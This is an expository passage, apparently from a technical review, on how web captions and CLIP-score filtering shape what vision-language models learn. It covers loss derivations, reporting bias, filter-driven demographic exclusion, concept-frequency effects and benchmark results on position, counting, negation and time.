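The CLIP-score filter is circular. OpenAI trained CLIP on text from the web, and LAION then used CLIP to decide which web texts matched their images. Other developers trained new CLIP models on the pairs that passed. If the first model's training data often paired product photographs with product titles, it learned to match the two and will give similar pairs high scores. The next model then trains on a dataset that favors such pairs.

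CLIP filtering keeps some bad image-text pairs and drops some good ones. *Sieve* (2024) attributes both kinds of error to CLIP's training on noisy labels. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that LAION-5B inherits the flaws and biases of the CLIP model used to filter it. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues suggest that the filter may in effect reproduce CLIP's training set, but they can't confirm this because that set is not public.

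The new model can still outperform the old one despite this circularity. Gadre and colleagues trained CLIP models on differently filtered versions of CommonPool and tested them on 38 tasks without training them on those tasks. They trained each model on 12.8 billion examples in total, repeating the smaller datasets several times.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Image-text retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
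|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| LAION's rule for English | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Top 30%, images like ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8% | 66.3% |

OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size, trained with the same amount of compute, reaches 75.5% on ImageNet. Training on random subsets of the pool did no better than training on all of it, so the improvement comes from which pairs the filter keeps, not from having fewer pairs.

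The gain from filtering depends on the test and on how much data is available. The filter that did best on ImageNet selects images resembling ImageNet's, so its lead there is unsurprising, and LAION's rule beat it at retrieval. When the researchers trained ten times as long on their smallest pool, of 12.8 million pairs, the unfiltered data scored 10.2% on ImageNet, compared with 8.8% for the top 30%. Discarding imperfect pairs is less useful when it means repeating the good ones many times.

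### Whose images and texts the filter removes

Hong and colleagues ran DataComp's CLIP-score filter on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and compared pass rates across groups. The overall rate was set at 30%. English text had the highest rate of any language, 48%, as expected from a model trained on English. Websites from non-Western countries generally had lower pass rates. The gap was smaller when the researchers looked only at English text, but did not always disappear.

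Texts with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than texts with other identity words. The researchers also ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and examined about 11,000 that contained a single face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. Girls and young women passed more often than boys and young men, but above the age of 20 men passed more often than women, and older women had especially low pass rates.

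Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups with fewer images to begin with lose a larger share of them. Their results on race fit the idea less well. They grouped faces by how CLIP represents them, and the group closest to white faces made up 66.8% of the total. Yet its pass rate was lower than those of the Latino and Black groups and higher only than the Asian group's, so a group's size is evidently not the only factor.

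These are software guesses about people, based on faces and keywords, and the study does not isolate the cause of the gaps. Pictures of older women might come more often from websites with poor alt text, in which case even an unbiased filter would remove more of them. Either way, the next model is trained on fewer of them. To fix this, a developer would need to know the cause, because a fairer CLIP model would not help if the alt text was bad.

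Pass rates also varied widely by type of website. Stock photography had the highest, 20 percentage points above the next category. Stock agencies need customers to find pictures by what they show, so their texts probably describe the images more closely than most alt text does. Worksheets from an online marketplace for teachers also passed at a high rate; images with words printed in them tend to match text that repeats those words.

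### What similarity leaves out

The case for the CLIP-score filter is mainly practical. LAION had 50 billion pairs to sort, far more than people could read. A CLIP model can compare each text with its image with little computation, and the filter will usually reject a jacket title attached to a kettle or a camera's file name attached to a bicycle. Such mismatched pairs are the least useful for training, and the filter did improve results in DataComp.

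But the score measures similarity, and a text can be similar to its image while leaving out most of what the image shows. The filter has no rule against such omissions, so the jacket's product title can pass while the news caption fails. When a caption fails, the filter discards the photograph too, however good it is, unless someone writes a new text for it.

A benchmark like ImageNet might not reveal the omissions either, since it tests only whether a model can name an object. Schuhmann and colleagues point to BASIC, another contrastive model, which did very well on ImageNet even though its developers had converted 5 billion of its 6.6 billion captions into bare lists of object categories.

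## What a model can learn from incomplete text

The loss, which is the number that training minimizes, determines what a model learns from the texts left after filtering. For both contrastive and generative models, a short calculation shows what the model would learn if it fitted unlimited data perfectly. The result shows which faults in web text can be fixed with more data.

### What the two losses reward

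A contrastive model computes s(x, t), the similarity between an image x and a text t, which is the same quantity as the CLIP score. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, write the loss for a batch of K pairs as

L = −(1/2K) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ) + log( exp(s(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xⱼ, tᵢ)/τ) ) ]

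Here i indexes one pair and j indexes every pair in the batch. The temperature τ sets how much a difference in similarity counts. The first fraction is the probability the model gives to image i's own text among all the texts in the batch, and the second is the probability it gives to text i's own image among all the images. The loss is zero only if every correct match has a probability of 1, which is impossible when images in the batch share a caption. If 18 images share the caption "Patent Drawing", the first term for each of them cannot fall below log 18, or about 2.9.

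To find the ideal score, take one image x and K texts, one of which came with x while the rest came with other images. As before, p(t|x) is how often web authors put text t beside an image like x, while p(t) is how often the text occurs overall. If text i is the match, the probability of drawing this set of texts is p(tᵢ|x) multiplied by p(tⱼ) for each of the others. Comparing this across all K candidates and cancelling what they have in common gives

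P(text i is the match) = [ p(tᵢ|x) / p(tᵢ) ] / Σⱼ [ p(tⱼ|x) / p(tⱼ) ]

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these. The formula has the same shape as the first fraction in the loss, so the two agree when

s(x, t)/τ = log[ p(t|x) / p(t) ] + constant

The first fraction alone would allow a different constant for each image. The second compares images for a single text, so the two together allow only one constant for all images. The ideal score therefore measures how much more likely a text is to appear with this image than in general. A real model can only approximate that score, because it has to compress every image and text into a fixed-length list of numbers.

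A generative model assigns a probability q to each token w, given the image and the tokens before it. Its loss for one text is

L = −Σₖ log q(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, x)

Multiplying the token probabilities gives q(t|x), the model's probability for the whole text t given the image x. The loss averaged over all the data is lowest when q(t|x) equals p(t|x), so the ideal generative model produces each text for an image exactly as often as web authors do.

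Neither the contrastive nor the generative loss has a term for whether the text is true or complete, but they treat uninformative text differently. Suppose that software puts the word "photo" beside 5% of all images, regardless of what they show. For a contrastive model, the ratio of the word's probability given the image to its overall probability is 0.05/0.05 = 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the word doesn't change any image's score. A generative model learns to write "photo" 5% of the time.

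### Dogs and sinks

Suppose a collection has a million images. Dogs appear in 100,000 of them, and 80,000 texts mention a dog. Sinks also appear in 100,000, but only 2,000 texts mention one, because people seldom take a photograph to show the sink. Let t mean that a text mentions the object. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that no text mentions an object that isn't in the image.

The result depends on which 2,000 sink images have texts that mention the sink. They might be a random sample of all the sink images, or they might all be among 5,000 product photographs from online shops, while the other 95,000 images show kitchens and have texts that never mention the sink.

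| | Dogs | Sinks, random sample | Sinks in product photographs | Sinks in kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Texts that mention the object | 80,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Chance of a mention beside such an image | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chance of a mention overall | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Ratio | 10 | 10 | 200 | 0 |

If the mentions are random, sinks get the same ratio as dogs. The chance of a mention appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving 1 divided by the share of images that show the object. The contrastive target therefore does not change, even though the captions omit 98% of the sinks.

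The rarity of "sink" still makes it harder to learn, because the model has 2,000 examples from which to learn what the word refers to, compared with 80,000 for "dog". The collection would have to grow to 40 million images to have as many texts about sinks as it now has about dogs.

A generative model does worse with the same random sample. Even if it matched the distribution of captions perfectly, it would mention the sink in only 2% of the pictures that show one, so it would be poor at describing kitchens to blind people. More data would only bring it closer to 2%. The model has still learned something about sinks, since it gives the word a higher probability when a sink is present. A developer could recover that knowledge by dividing p(t|x) by the word's overall frequency, which gives the contrastive ratio.

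If sinks are mentioned only in text paired with product photographs, the contrastive target changes too, and the model learns something like "sink for sale". Whenever a kitchen photograph and the text of a sink listing are in the same batch, training lowers their similarity, even though the kitchen has a sink in it. A real model would probably still match kitchen photographs with the word "sink" to some extent, because a sink in a kitchen looks rather like one in a catalogue, but the loss works against this.

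Most cases will lie in between. If 1,500 of the texts came from the product photographs and 500 from the kitchens, the ratios would be 150 and about 2.6, so kitchens would rank above pictures with no sink but far below the product photographs.

### Rare, selective and false mention

The example separates two kinds of missing information that people tend to group together. In rare mention, writers seldom name a thing, but they are equally likely to name it in any picture that shows it. In selective mention, the chance that they name it varies among the pictures that show it. A third case, false mention, occurs when the text names something the image doesn't show.

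The argument that Jia and colleagues made for ALIGN, that enough scale makes up for noisy text, holds for rare mention in a contrastive model. A larger collection contains more texts about sinks, and the ideal score was right from the start. It also holds for false mention if the errors are random. Suppose that a fault moves a share ε of the texts to randomly chosen images. A pair whose ratio was r then has the ratio

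(1 − ε) r + ε

If a fifth of the texts are misplaced, a ratio of 10 falls to 8.2 and a ratio of 0 rises to 0.2. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order, so with enough data the model can still pick the right text.

Unlike random omission, systematic false mention can make a model rank the wrong images first. Suppose that 2,000 texts mention sinks at random, as before, and that a furniture shop also writes "sink cabinet" beside 1,000 photographs of cabinets with no sink in view. Mentions of sinks now make up 0.3% of the collection. The ratio is 1/0.003, or about 333, for the cabinets and 0.02/0.003, or about 7, for real sinks. The cabinets will therefore come first in a search for "sink", and adding another thousand shops that do the same would not change that.

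| Kind of mention | Contrastive model with more data | Generative model with more data |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Learns the object | Still seldom mentions it |
| Selective | Learns which pictures get a mention | Copies the habit |
| False, at random | Right order, smaller differences | Still writes some unrelated text |
| False, systematic | Learns the error | Repeats the error |

More data from the same kinds of page doesn't help with selective mention, but data from authors with different habits might. For example, adding property listings, whose authors have a reason to mention a kitchen's sink, would change p(t|x) itself.

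Xing, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Rewrite Caption Semantics*, used this kind of variety to fill in words missing from captions. They were training models for segmentation, the task of labelling every region of an image. One of their example captions left out the person, the grass and the sky. Searching for better-matching captions with CLIP recovered "person" but not "grass" or "sky", which they attribute to CLIP's own training on captions that name only what stands out. They then searched for similar images instead, pooled the concepts in those images' captions, and ranked the concepts by how well they fitted the original image. Adding these concepts to the training text improved results on eight segmentation benchmarks. This method can only add concepts that appear in the captions of similar images.

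### Separating presence from mention

The three kinds of mention correspond to parts of a formula from Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*. They split the chance that a person mentions a concept into whether it is present and whether it is worth mentioning:

p(mention | x) = p(mention | present, x) · p(present | x) + p(mention | absent, x) · p(absent | x)

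In rare mention, p(mention | present, x) is small but the same for every image x. In selective mention, it varies with the image. False mention adds the term p(mention | absent, x) p(absent | x). A classifier trained directly on captions or tags learns only the total, p(mention | x), so it predicts whether people would mention an object, not whether the object is present.

Misra and colleagues trained one network with two outputs per concept, one for presence and one for mention. Its only labels were human mentions, which are not enough to separate the two. A 2% chance of a mention could mean that a sink is certainly there but seldom worth mentioning, or that there is only a 2% chance of a sink at all. The researchers therefore set mention and presence equal at first, then let them differ halfway through training.

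The experiment used about 80,000 MS-COCO images and the 1,000 most common words in their captions. MS-COCO also labels the objects in each image separately, so the researchers could check whether the object was present for 73 of these words. They measured mean average precision, which is 100 when, for every object, the classifier ranks all images with the object above all images without it.

| Training method | Mean average precision, 73 objects |
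|---|---|
| Predict mentions directly | 63.7 |
| Separate presence from mention | 66.8 |
| Train on the true object labels | 76.3 |

The split recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to the captions. Extra parameters don't explain the gain, since a control network of the same size did no better than the original.

Another comparison shows that what people mention depends on the image. The direct method scored 34.0 at predicting the words in the captions. Allowing for omission at the same rate in every image raised the score only to 34.3, while letting the rate vary with the image raised it to 36.3. The network learned, for example, that people are more likely to mention a fence between a bear and a person than one at a football match. These captions came from writers paid to describe the pictures, with five captions for each image, whereas web authors have much less reason to be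 thorough.

On photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, the network's score for predicting tags almost doubled, from 5.7 to 11.2. But the test used the photographers' own tags as the correct answers, so the network had become better at predicting tags, not necessarily at recognizing what the photographs show.

Misra and colleagues also note that people describe a yellow scooter as yellow, but not yellow bananas. Suppose that, of 1,000 banana photographs, 900 show yellow bananas and 100 show green ones, and that writers mention the colour for 5% of the yellow photographs and 60% of the green. The word "yellow" would then appear in 45 texts and "green" in 60. This would not mislead an ideal contrastive model that can detect the colour, because the chance of a mention cancels, as it did for sinks. A generative model would leave out the colour of most yellow bananas, as people do.

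But if the model sees only a black-and-white copy of the photograph, both losses give a bad answer. Nine in ten bananas are yellow, yet the generative model is more likely to write "green" (6%) than "yellow" (4.5%), and the contrastive score is the same for both words. So a reporting bias that is harmless when the picture shows the answer can cause errors when the model has to guess.

### When the text always leaves something out

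Cai and colleagues study a harsher case, in which all the texts in a dataset leave out the same things. In their mathematical model, an image depends on factors such as shape, size and colour, and on details like camera noise that no text would describe. A text includes some of the factors and may misstate some of those. In their example, a large black cat is paired with the text "A cat that is red color", which omits the size and changes the colour, so only the shape is described correctly.

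The model turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called its representation. According to their theorem, this representation will depend only on the factors that the text always includes and never alters.

The proof doesn't use the contrastive loss itself. It uses a surrogate, a simpler loss with a similar purpose:

L = E‖f(x) − g(t)‖ − ½ [ H(f(x)) + H(g(t)) ]

Here f(x) and g(t) are the lists of numbers for the image and the text, and E is the average over all pairs. H is entropy, which is highest when the lists spread evenly over the available space. A model therefore lowers the loss by giving each image the same list of numbers as its text and spreading the lists for different pairs apart.

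The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The factors vary continuously, and their probability distributions are smooth.
- The image determines all its factors, and the text determines all the factors it includes.
- The same factors are missing from every text.
- Errors occur at random, whatever the picture shows, and can replace a value with any other.
- The two parts of the model can compute any smooth function, and each outputs exactly as many numbers as there are surviving factors.

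The proof then goes as follows:

1. A perfect solution exists. Both parts of the model can read off the surviving factors and rescale them to fill the space evenly. Every image then coincides with its text, and the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. Any other solution that reaches zero must also have coinciding pairs and evenly spread outputs.
2. Camera noise varies independently of the text, and writing style varies independently of the image. If the two outputs always coincide, neither can depend on noise or style.
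3. The text carries no separate trace of an omitted factor, so its output can't respond to one. The image's output has to match the text's, so it can't respond either.
4. A random error changes a factor in the text but leaves the image as it was. To keep matching the image, the text's output must ignore the change. Repeating this for every factor that errors can affect removes them all.
5. Only the surviving factors are left. Since the outputs still fill the space evenly, the model cannot have squashed these factors together, and almost everywhere a small change in one of them changes the output.

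The last step guarantees recovery only locally, because two very different images could still produce the same output. An earlier version of the paper claimed full recovery, and the current one includes a counterexample to that claim.

Cai and colleagues note that the surrogate and the contrastive loss need not have the same solutions. The difference matters most for factors that the texts describe correctly only some of the time. If one text in ten gives the wrong colour, a model that minimises the surrogate drops colour completely, because any mismatch keeps the loss above zero. An ideal contrastive model would still learn colour, because with four equally common colours and 90% of texts correct, the right colour has a ratio of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 and each wrong one about 0.13.

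The theorem covers factors that are missing from every text, and Cai and colleagues leave random omission to future work. In the random version of the sink example, the sink stays in the contrastive target even when 98% of the texts omit it, which suggests that other randomly omitted factors would stay too. The theorem fits the other version better, since its texts never mention the kitchen sink.

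It shares one conclusion with the ratio, that more samples from the same source leave the ideal solution unchanged. Losing a factor can sometimes help. In one simulation, some factors were distributed differently in testing than in training, and models whose training text had left out those factors performed better under that change.

### What the model can still guess

Cai and colleagues trained models with a contrastive loss on simulated data generated from ten factors. In one simulation, the text omitted two factors, altered two others with a probability of 75%, and kept the remaining six. They then tried to predict each factor from the trained model's image representation. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

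| Factors | R² when factors are independent | R² when factors are related |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the text | 0.96–0.99 | 0.99 |
| Altered | 0.00–0.01 | 0.57–0.68 |
| Omitted | 0.00 | 0.64 |

The model lost the missing factors only when nothing else indicated them. If texts mention kitchens but never sinks, a model can still infer that a kitchen has a sink, and it will usually be right. But because it relies on the usual connection between the two, it would infer the same about a kitchen whose sink had been removed.

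It is unclear how much detail such guesses can supply. Koepke and colleagues compared separately trained image and language models by measuring how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours the two had in common. The overlap was 13.5% in a collection of 1,024 pairs and 0.8% in one of 15 million. The models grouped items into similar broad categories but arranged the items within them differently, and richer captions did not eliminate the difference. This suggests that a model can use general knowledge from text to infer that a kitchen has a sink more readily than to infer what a particular sink looks like.

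### Why objects come first

Even when the ideal score is correct, a model of limited size can't keep everything, and training favours whatever reduces the loss most. In the random version of the sink example, knowing whether a picture shows a dog removes about 0.33 bits of uncertainty about whether its text mentions one, while the figure for sinks is about 0.007 bits. Learning to recognise dogs therefore reduces the loss about fifty times as much as learning to recognise sinks, though both appear in the same number of pictures.

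In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) tested 98 contrastive models for a bias towards objects over attributes such as colour. They measured how much higher a model's similarity score was for two images that share an object than for two that don't, subtracted the same difference for attributes, and halved the result. Most of the models had a positive result, which means a bias towards objects. Models trained on more than 140 million image-text pairs tended to have a smaller bias than those trained on fewer.

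Schrodi and colleagues argue that the bias toward objects depends on how likely a word is to appear in the caption of a given image. Someone captioning a red car is more likely to write "car" than "red", even though "red" may occur in a great many texts. Word counts don't explain the bias, because words for attributes are more common than words for objects in the captions of LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B.

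To test this, researchers made a dataset of handwritten digits with five attributes, including colour, size and swelling. Every caption named the digit. In one version, each digit word and each attribute word occurred in 10% of the captions. There are ten digits but only two words for swelling, so only 20% of the captions mentioned swelling. In other versions, the captions mentioned the attributes more often, up to 100% of the time. The researchers trained models that turned each image into a list of 12, 15 or 18 numbers.

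| Captions that mention swelling | Object bias, 12 numbers | Object bias, 15 numbers | Object bias, 18 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 47% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 73% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The bias fell by a third to two thirds as the captions became more complete. Models trained on captions that always named another factor, such as colour or thickness, became biased towards that factor instead. This is strong evidence that writing habits cause much of the bias.

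Some of the gap between digit and swelling remained even when every caption mentioned every attribute, probably because the ideal score is higher for a matching digit word. A digit word fits one image in ten and a swelling word fits one in two, so their ratios are 10 and 2, and the digit word does more to pick out the right image.

Schrodi and colleagues then tested the same idea on real text. They trained three models on about 9.3 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, one with full captions, one with a randomly chosen half of each caption, and one with a randomly chosen quarter. The full-caption and half-caption models ended with nearly the same validation loss, but the full-caption model was clearly better at retrieval. A low loss shows that a model has fitted its texts, but it is a poor measure of how much information those texts contained.

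The shorter captions also widened the modality gap, the distance between the region where a contrastive model puts its images and the region where it puts its texts. When a text leaves out most of an image, the model can't bring the two fully together, and it can lower its loss further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the texts with copies of the images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap after training was 0.006 with exact copies and 0.149 when they randomly cropped half of the copies.

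How much this harms a finished model is less certain. Across the 98 models, those with a smaller object bias did not tend to recognize attributes better. Models that were better at recognizing objects were generally better at recognizing attributes too. Models with a larger modality gap tended to perform slightly better, probably because of other differences, such as model size. Among models trained on the same dataset, a larger gap went with worse performance in seven of ten comparisons, but few of those results were statistically significant.

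### How many examples a concept needs

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how a concept's rarity in training data affects model performance. They compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each one occurred in five training sets, including Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M. They included an image-text pair in the count only if the text contained the word for the concept and image-tagging software also found the concept in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

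Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each tenfold increase in examples improved it by about the same amount. The trend held without the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic pairs. On this trend, the gap in performance between dogs, with the 80,000 texts, and sinks, with the 2,000, would be about 1.6 times the gain from a tenfold increase. Making the whole collection ten times larger would improve performance on both equally, so the gap would remain, at least until the model could hardly improve on dogs.

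The study compares different concepts, and rare ones may be harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. It therefore doesn't show how much better a model would get at recognising sinks if its training data included more texts about them.

More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 new test images of 290 of the rarest, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these images than on ImageNet, though the gap was narrower for larger models. The same concepts tended to be rare in all four datasets they compared, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept frequencies in any two, so combining web collections would do little to fill the gaps.

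The researchers also counted pairs whose image and text shared no concept. These made up 5.3% of LAION-400M, about 17% of both Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M, and 36.5% of a collection from Flickr. The figure for Conceptual Captions is surprising, since its developers had kept only pairs in which at least one word matched a label for the image. The two groups used different software and different lists of concepts, which probably explains much of the discrepancy. The count also misses most omissions, because a photo of a kitchen still shares a concept with its text if the text mentions only the table.

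A low count can mean that few pictures show a thing or that few writers mention it. The trend held whether the researchers counted texts alone or images alone, so it does not distinguish between these causes. They need different remedies. A model that fails on the tropical kingbird probably needs more pictures of the bird, while one that fails on sinks may already have 100,000 pictures of them and need texts that mention them.

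## What captions leave out: position, number, negation and time

People who write captions rarely mention where things are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened just before or after. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary habits of communication keep these facts out of captions, however large the dataset, and that vision-language models handle them badly as a result. Their evidence for the omissions is strong. It is less clear that the omissions cause the models' failures, because the contrastive loss is a competing explanation.

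### Why nobody writes "no parrots"

Most people who see a photograph of a cat to the left of a dog would write "a cat and a dog", although "a cat left of a dog" gives more information. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such choices in 1975 by proposing that people in conversation follow four maxims and expect others to do the same. The maxims are to give as much information as the listener needs but no more (quantity), say only what you have evidence for (quality), keep to the point (relevance), and avoid ambiguity (manner).

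"A cat left of a dog" fits these maxims poorly. The reader probably doesn't need to know which side the cat is on, but will assume it matters because the caption mentions it. The phrase is also ambiguous, since "left" could mean the viewer's left or the dog's. Finally, it uses the dog to locate the cat. People usually locate a small, movable thing by a larger, fixed one, so they would write "a poster above a bed" rather than "a bed under a poster". Cats and dogs are similar in size and both move around, so neither is a natural landmark for the other.

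Kamath and colleagues explain the other omissions in much the same way. Counting six cats takes effort, and few readers care whether there are six or seven, so "a group of cats" is enough. The picture of the cat and the dog contains no parrots, but many other things are missing too, and a caption that mentioned the lack of parrots would suggest that somebody had expected one. If a photograph shows a boy throwing a ball, the fact that the ball will fall is too obvious to mention, and the writer may not know what the boy did earlier.

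Caption writers mention position or absence when a reader has a reason to ask about it. An animal shelter might write that the cat on the left needs a home, and a hotel might advertise a beach with no crowds. Such mentions are therefore selective as well as rare.

### Counting the omissions

Kamath and colleagues measured these omissions by searching training captions for keywords. They used "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for position, "before" and "after" for time, "not" and "n't" for negation, and the numbers from two to ten, as words or digits, for counting. Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so the researchers checked 100 matches by hand for each skill in each dataset and reduced the totals to reflect the share that described something visible in the image. In LAION-2B, for example, 8.8% of captions contained a number, but the number was a count of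 objects in the picture in only about a fifth of them, which gives an estimate of 1.7%.

| Training text | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| MS-COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are generative models with public training data. GPT-4 wrote much of the training text for LLaVA-1.5, and people dictated captions for Molmo. The word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions.

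Much of the variation comes from the instructions dataset builders gave. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo requested object counts and positions. MS-COCO's told annotators not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, and its captions mention time even less often than LAION's. GPT-4 used many position and number words but often used them wrongly, for instance writing "left of" for something on the right.

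The estimates are probably too low. The search for negation missed "no" and "without", the words most people would use to describe an empty beach or a building with no windows. The search for position missed "behind" and "above", and the researchers deliberately left out "on" because captions mostly use it in phrases like "on sale". Some estimates also depend on very few examples, such as Molmo's 0.3% for time, which comes from about ten genuine cases among the 100 checked. But the earlier *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) also found common spatial prepositions in only 0.2% of LAION-2B.

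### Four tests

Kamath and colleagues then adapted four existing benchmarks to test these skills. In each, the model has to choose the right answer for an image:

- **Position:** About 400 photographs show two household objects, such as a mug and a table. The four captions differ only in whether the mug is on, under, left of or right of the table.
- **Counting:** Each of 507 images shows between two and ten of something, and the captions give every number in that range, as in "3 light bulbs".
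- **Negation:** Each of 800 images shows one object, with four captions saying that it is "not" something. The object has three of the four attributes, so only one caption is true.
- **Time:** There are 200 questions, each with one image and two captions. One caption places the scene before an event and the other places it after.

| Model | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
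| CLIP, smallest | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| CLIP, largest | 28.4% | 59.0% | 12.7% | 52.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.6% | 47.3% | 33.4% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-O | 75.5% | 77.5% | 38.4% | 78.0% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.3% | 85.8% | 56.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
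| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% | 92.3% | 42.0% | 83.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CLIP models here, which are open versions trained on LAION, score well below chance on negation. A model that ignored the word "not" would choose the attribute that best fits the object, which is nearly always the wrong answer. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP answered correctly on exactly the images where it misjudged the attribute, so it seems to ignore the word completely.

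Several generative models from 2024 almost solved the position test, and o1 came close to human performance on questions about time. Their developers have not published the training data, so these scores can't show whether ordinary captions were enough.

### More data, larger models and more languages

Scale did little to improve these skills in models trained on LAION. The researchers tested 32 CLIP models of various sizes, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs. Errors on ImageNet fell steeply as computing power increased, but errors on position and time did not fall at all, and the error rate on negation stayed at about 87%. Counting improved, but the researchers' fitted curve suggests that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

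The flat result for position is surprising if rarity is the only problem. At a rate of 0.1%, the smallest dataset has about 80,000 captions that mention position and the largest about 2 million. If position followed the trend that Udandarao and colleagues found for objects, this 25-fold increase should produce a clear gain. Cai and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain the failure either, because it concerns facts missing from every caption.

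Kamath and colleagues suggest that these words are also harder to learn than colour names. Black looks much the same on a shoe as on a horse, but a scene "before a game" and one "before an exam" have almost nothing visible in common. That could explain why 2 million examples are too few, but not why more examples brought no progress.

Kamath and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained partly on captions translated into English from other languages. People from different cultures mention different things in a picture, so these captions might have filled some gaps. The model scored 27.4% on position, 23.3% on counting, 15.5% on negation and 51.5% on time. They conclude that speakers of every language omit these kinds of information.

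That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The scores for position and time were close to guessing with or without the translations, and negation improved slightly. The only large drop was in counting, from 43.4%. The counting test uses images from LAION's English data, which may have favoured the English-only model. A more direct check would be to count the position words and negations in the translated captions.

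### Asking people for what they leave out

People may omit these facts because they are hard to put into words. To test this, Kamath and colleagues took 100 MS-COCO images and recruited people online to caption them under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from MS-COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, the caption collection made for Molmo. In the fourth, which they wrote themselves, the researchers explicitly asked for position, number, negation and time. Every caption had to be at least eight words long. The researchers then read the captions and counted how many included each kind of information.

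| Captions that included | MS-COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Counting | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Time | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

After the request, captions mentioned negation and time much more often. The images were the same throughout, so different pictures can't explain the increase. This is good evidence that people had been leaving this information out, not that they were unable to express it. The result for position is weaker. Only 14% of the requested captions mentioned it, compared with 8% in MS-COCO, and with 100 captions in each group that difference could be due to chance. People fitting four kinds of information into a short caption may drop the one that seems least useful.

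Longer captions alone don't fix the problem, because they supply more of what people already tend to mention. In a further test, the researchers kept MS-COCO's instructions and added a 50-word minimum. Of the 50 captions they collected, 10 mentioned position and 25 gave a number, about twice the earlier rates, but none included negation or time.

### Do the omissions cause the failures?

The annotator experiment explains why captions leave these details out, but it doesn't test a model. Kamath and colleagues link captions to models by pointing out that models do better on skills that appear more often in their training text. The comparison between LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo supports this for only two of the four skills. Molmo's training text has more counting and negation, and Molmo scores higher on both. But Molmo's training text has less than half as much about position as LLaVA-1.5's, and Molmo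 still beats both LLaVA-1.5 models on position by a wide margin. Molmo also scores higher on time, even though its text seems to mention time less often, but the estimates of how often are too rough to mean much.

Molmo's developers trained it on the coordinates of objects in images as well as on captions, which gave it information about position that the keyword search doesn't count. Other differences between models also affect position scores. The larger LLaVA-1.5 model scores 24 points higher than the smaller one, although both were trained on the same data. The two Molmo models have the same number of parameters and were trained on much the same data, but they start from different language models, and their scores differ by 12 points.

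The counting scores are also less reliable because CLIP may have seen the test images in training. The original benchmark took its images and captions from LAION. The researchers shortened the captions to reduce this advantage, but they can't rule it out. CLIP's relatively good counting may therefore come partly from familiar images, as well as from the greater number of captions that contain numbers.

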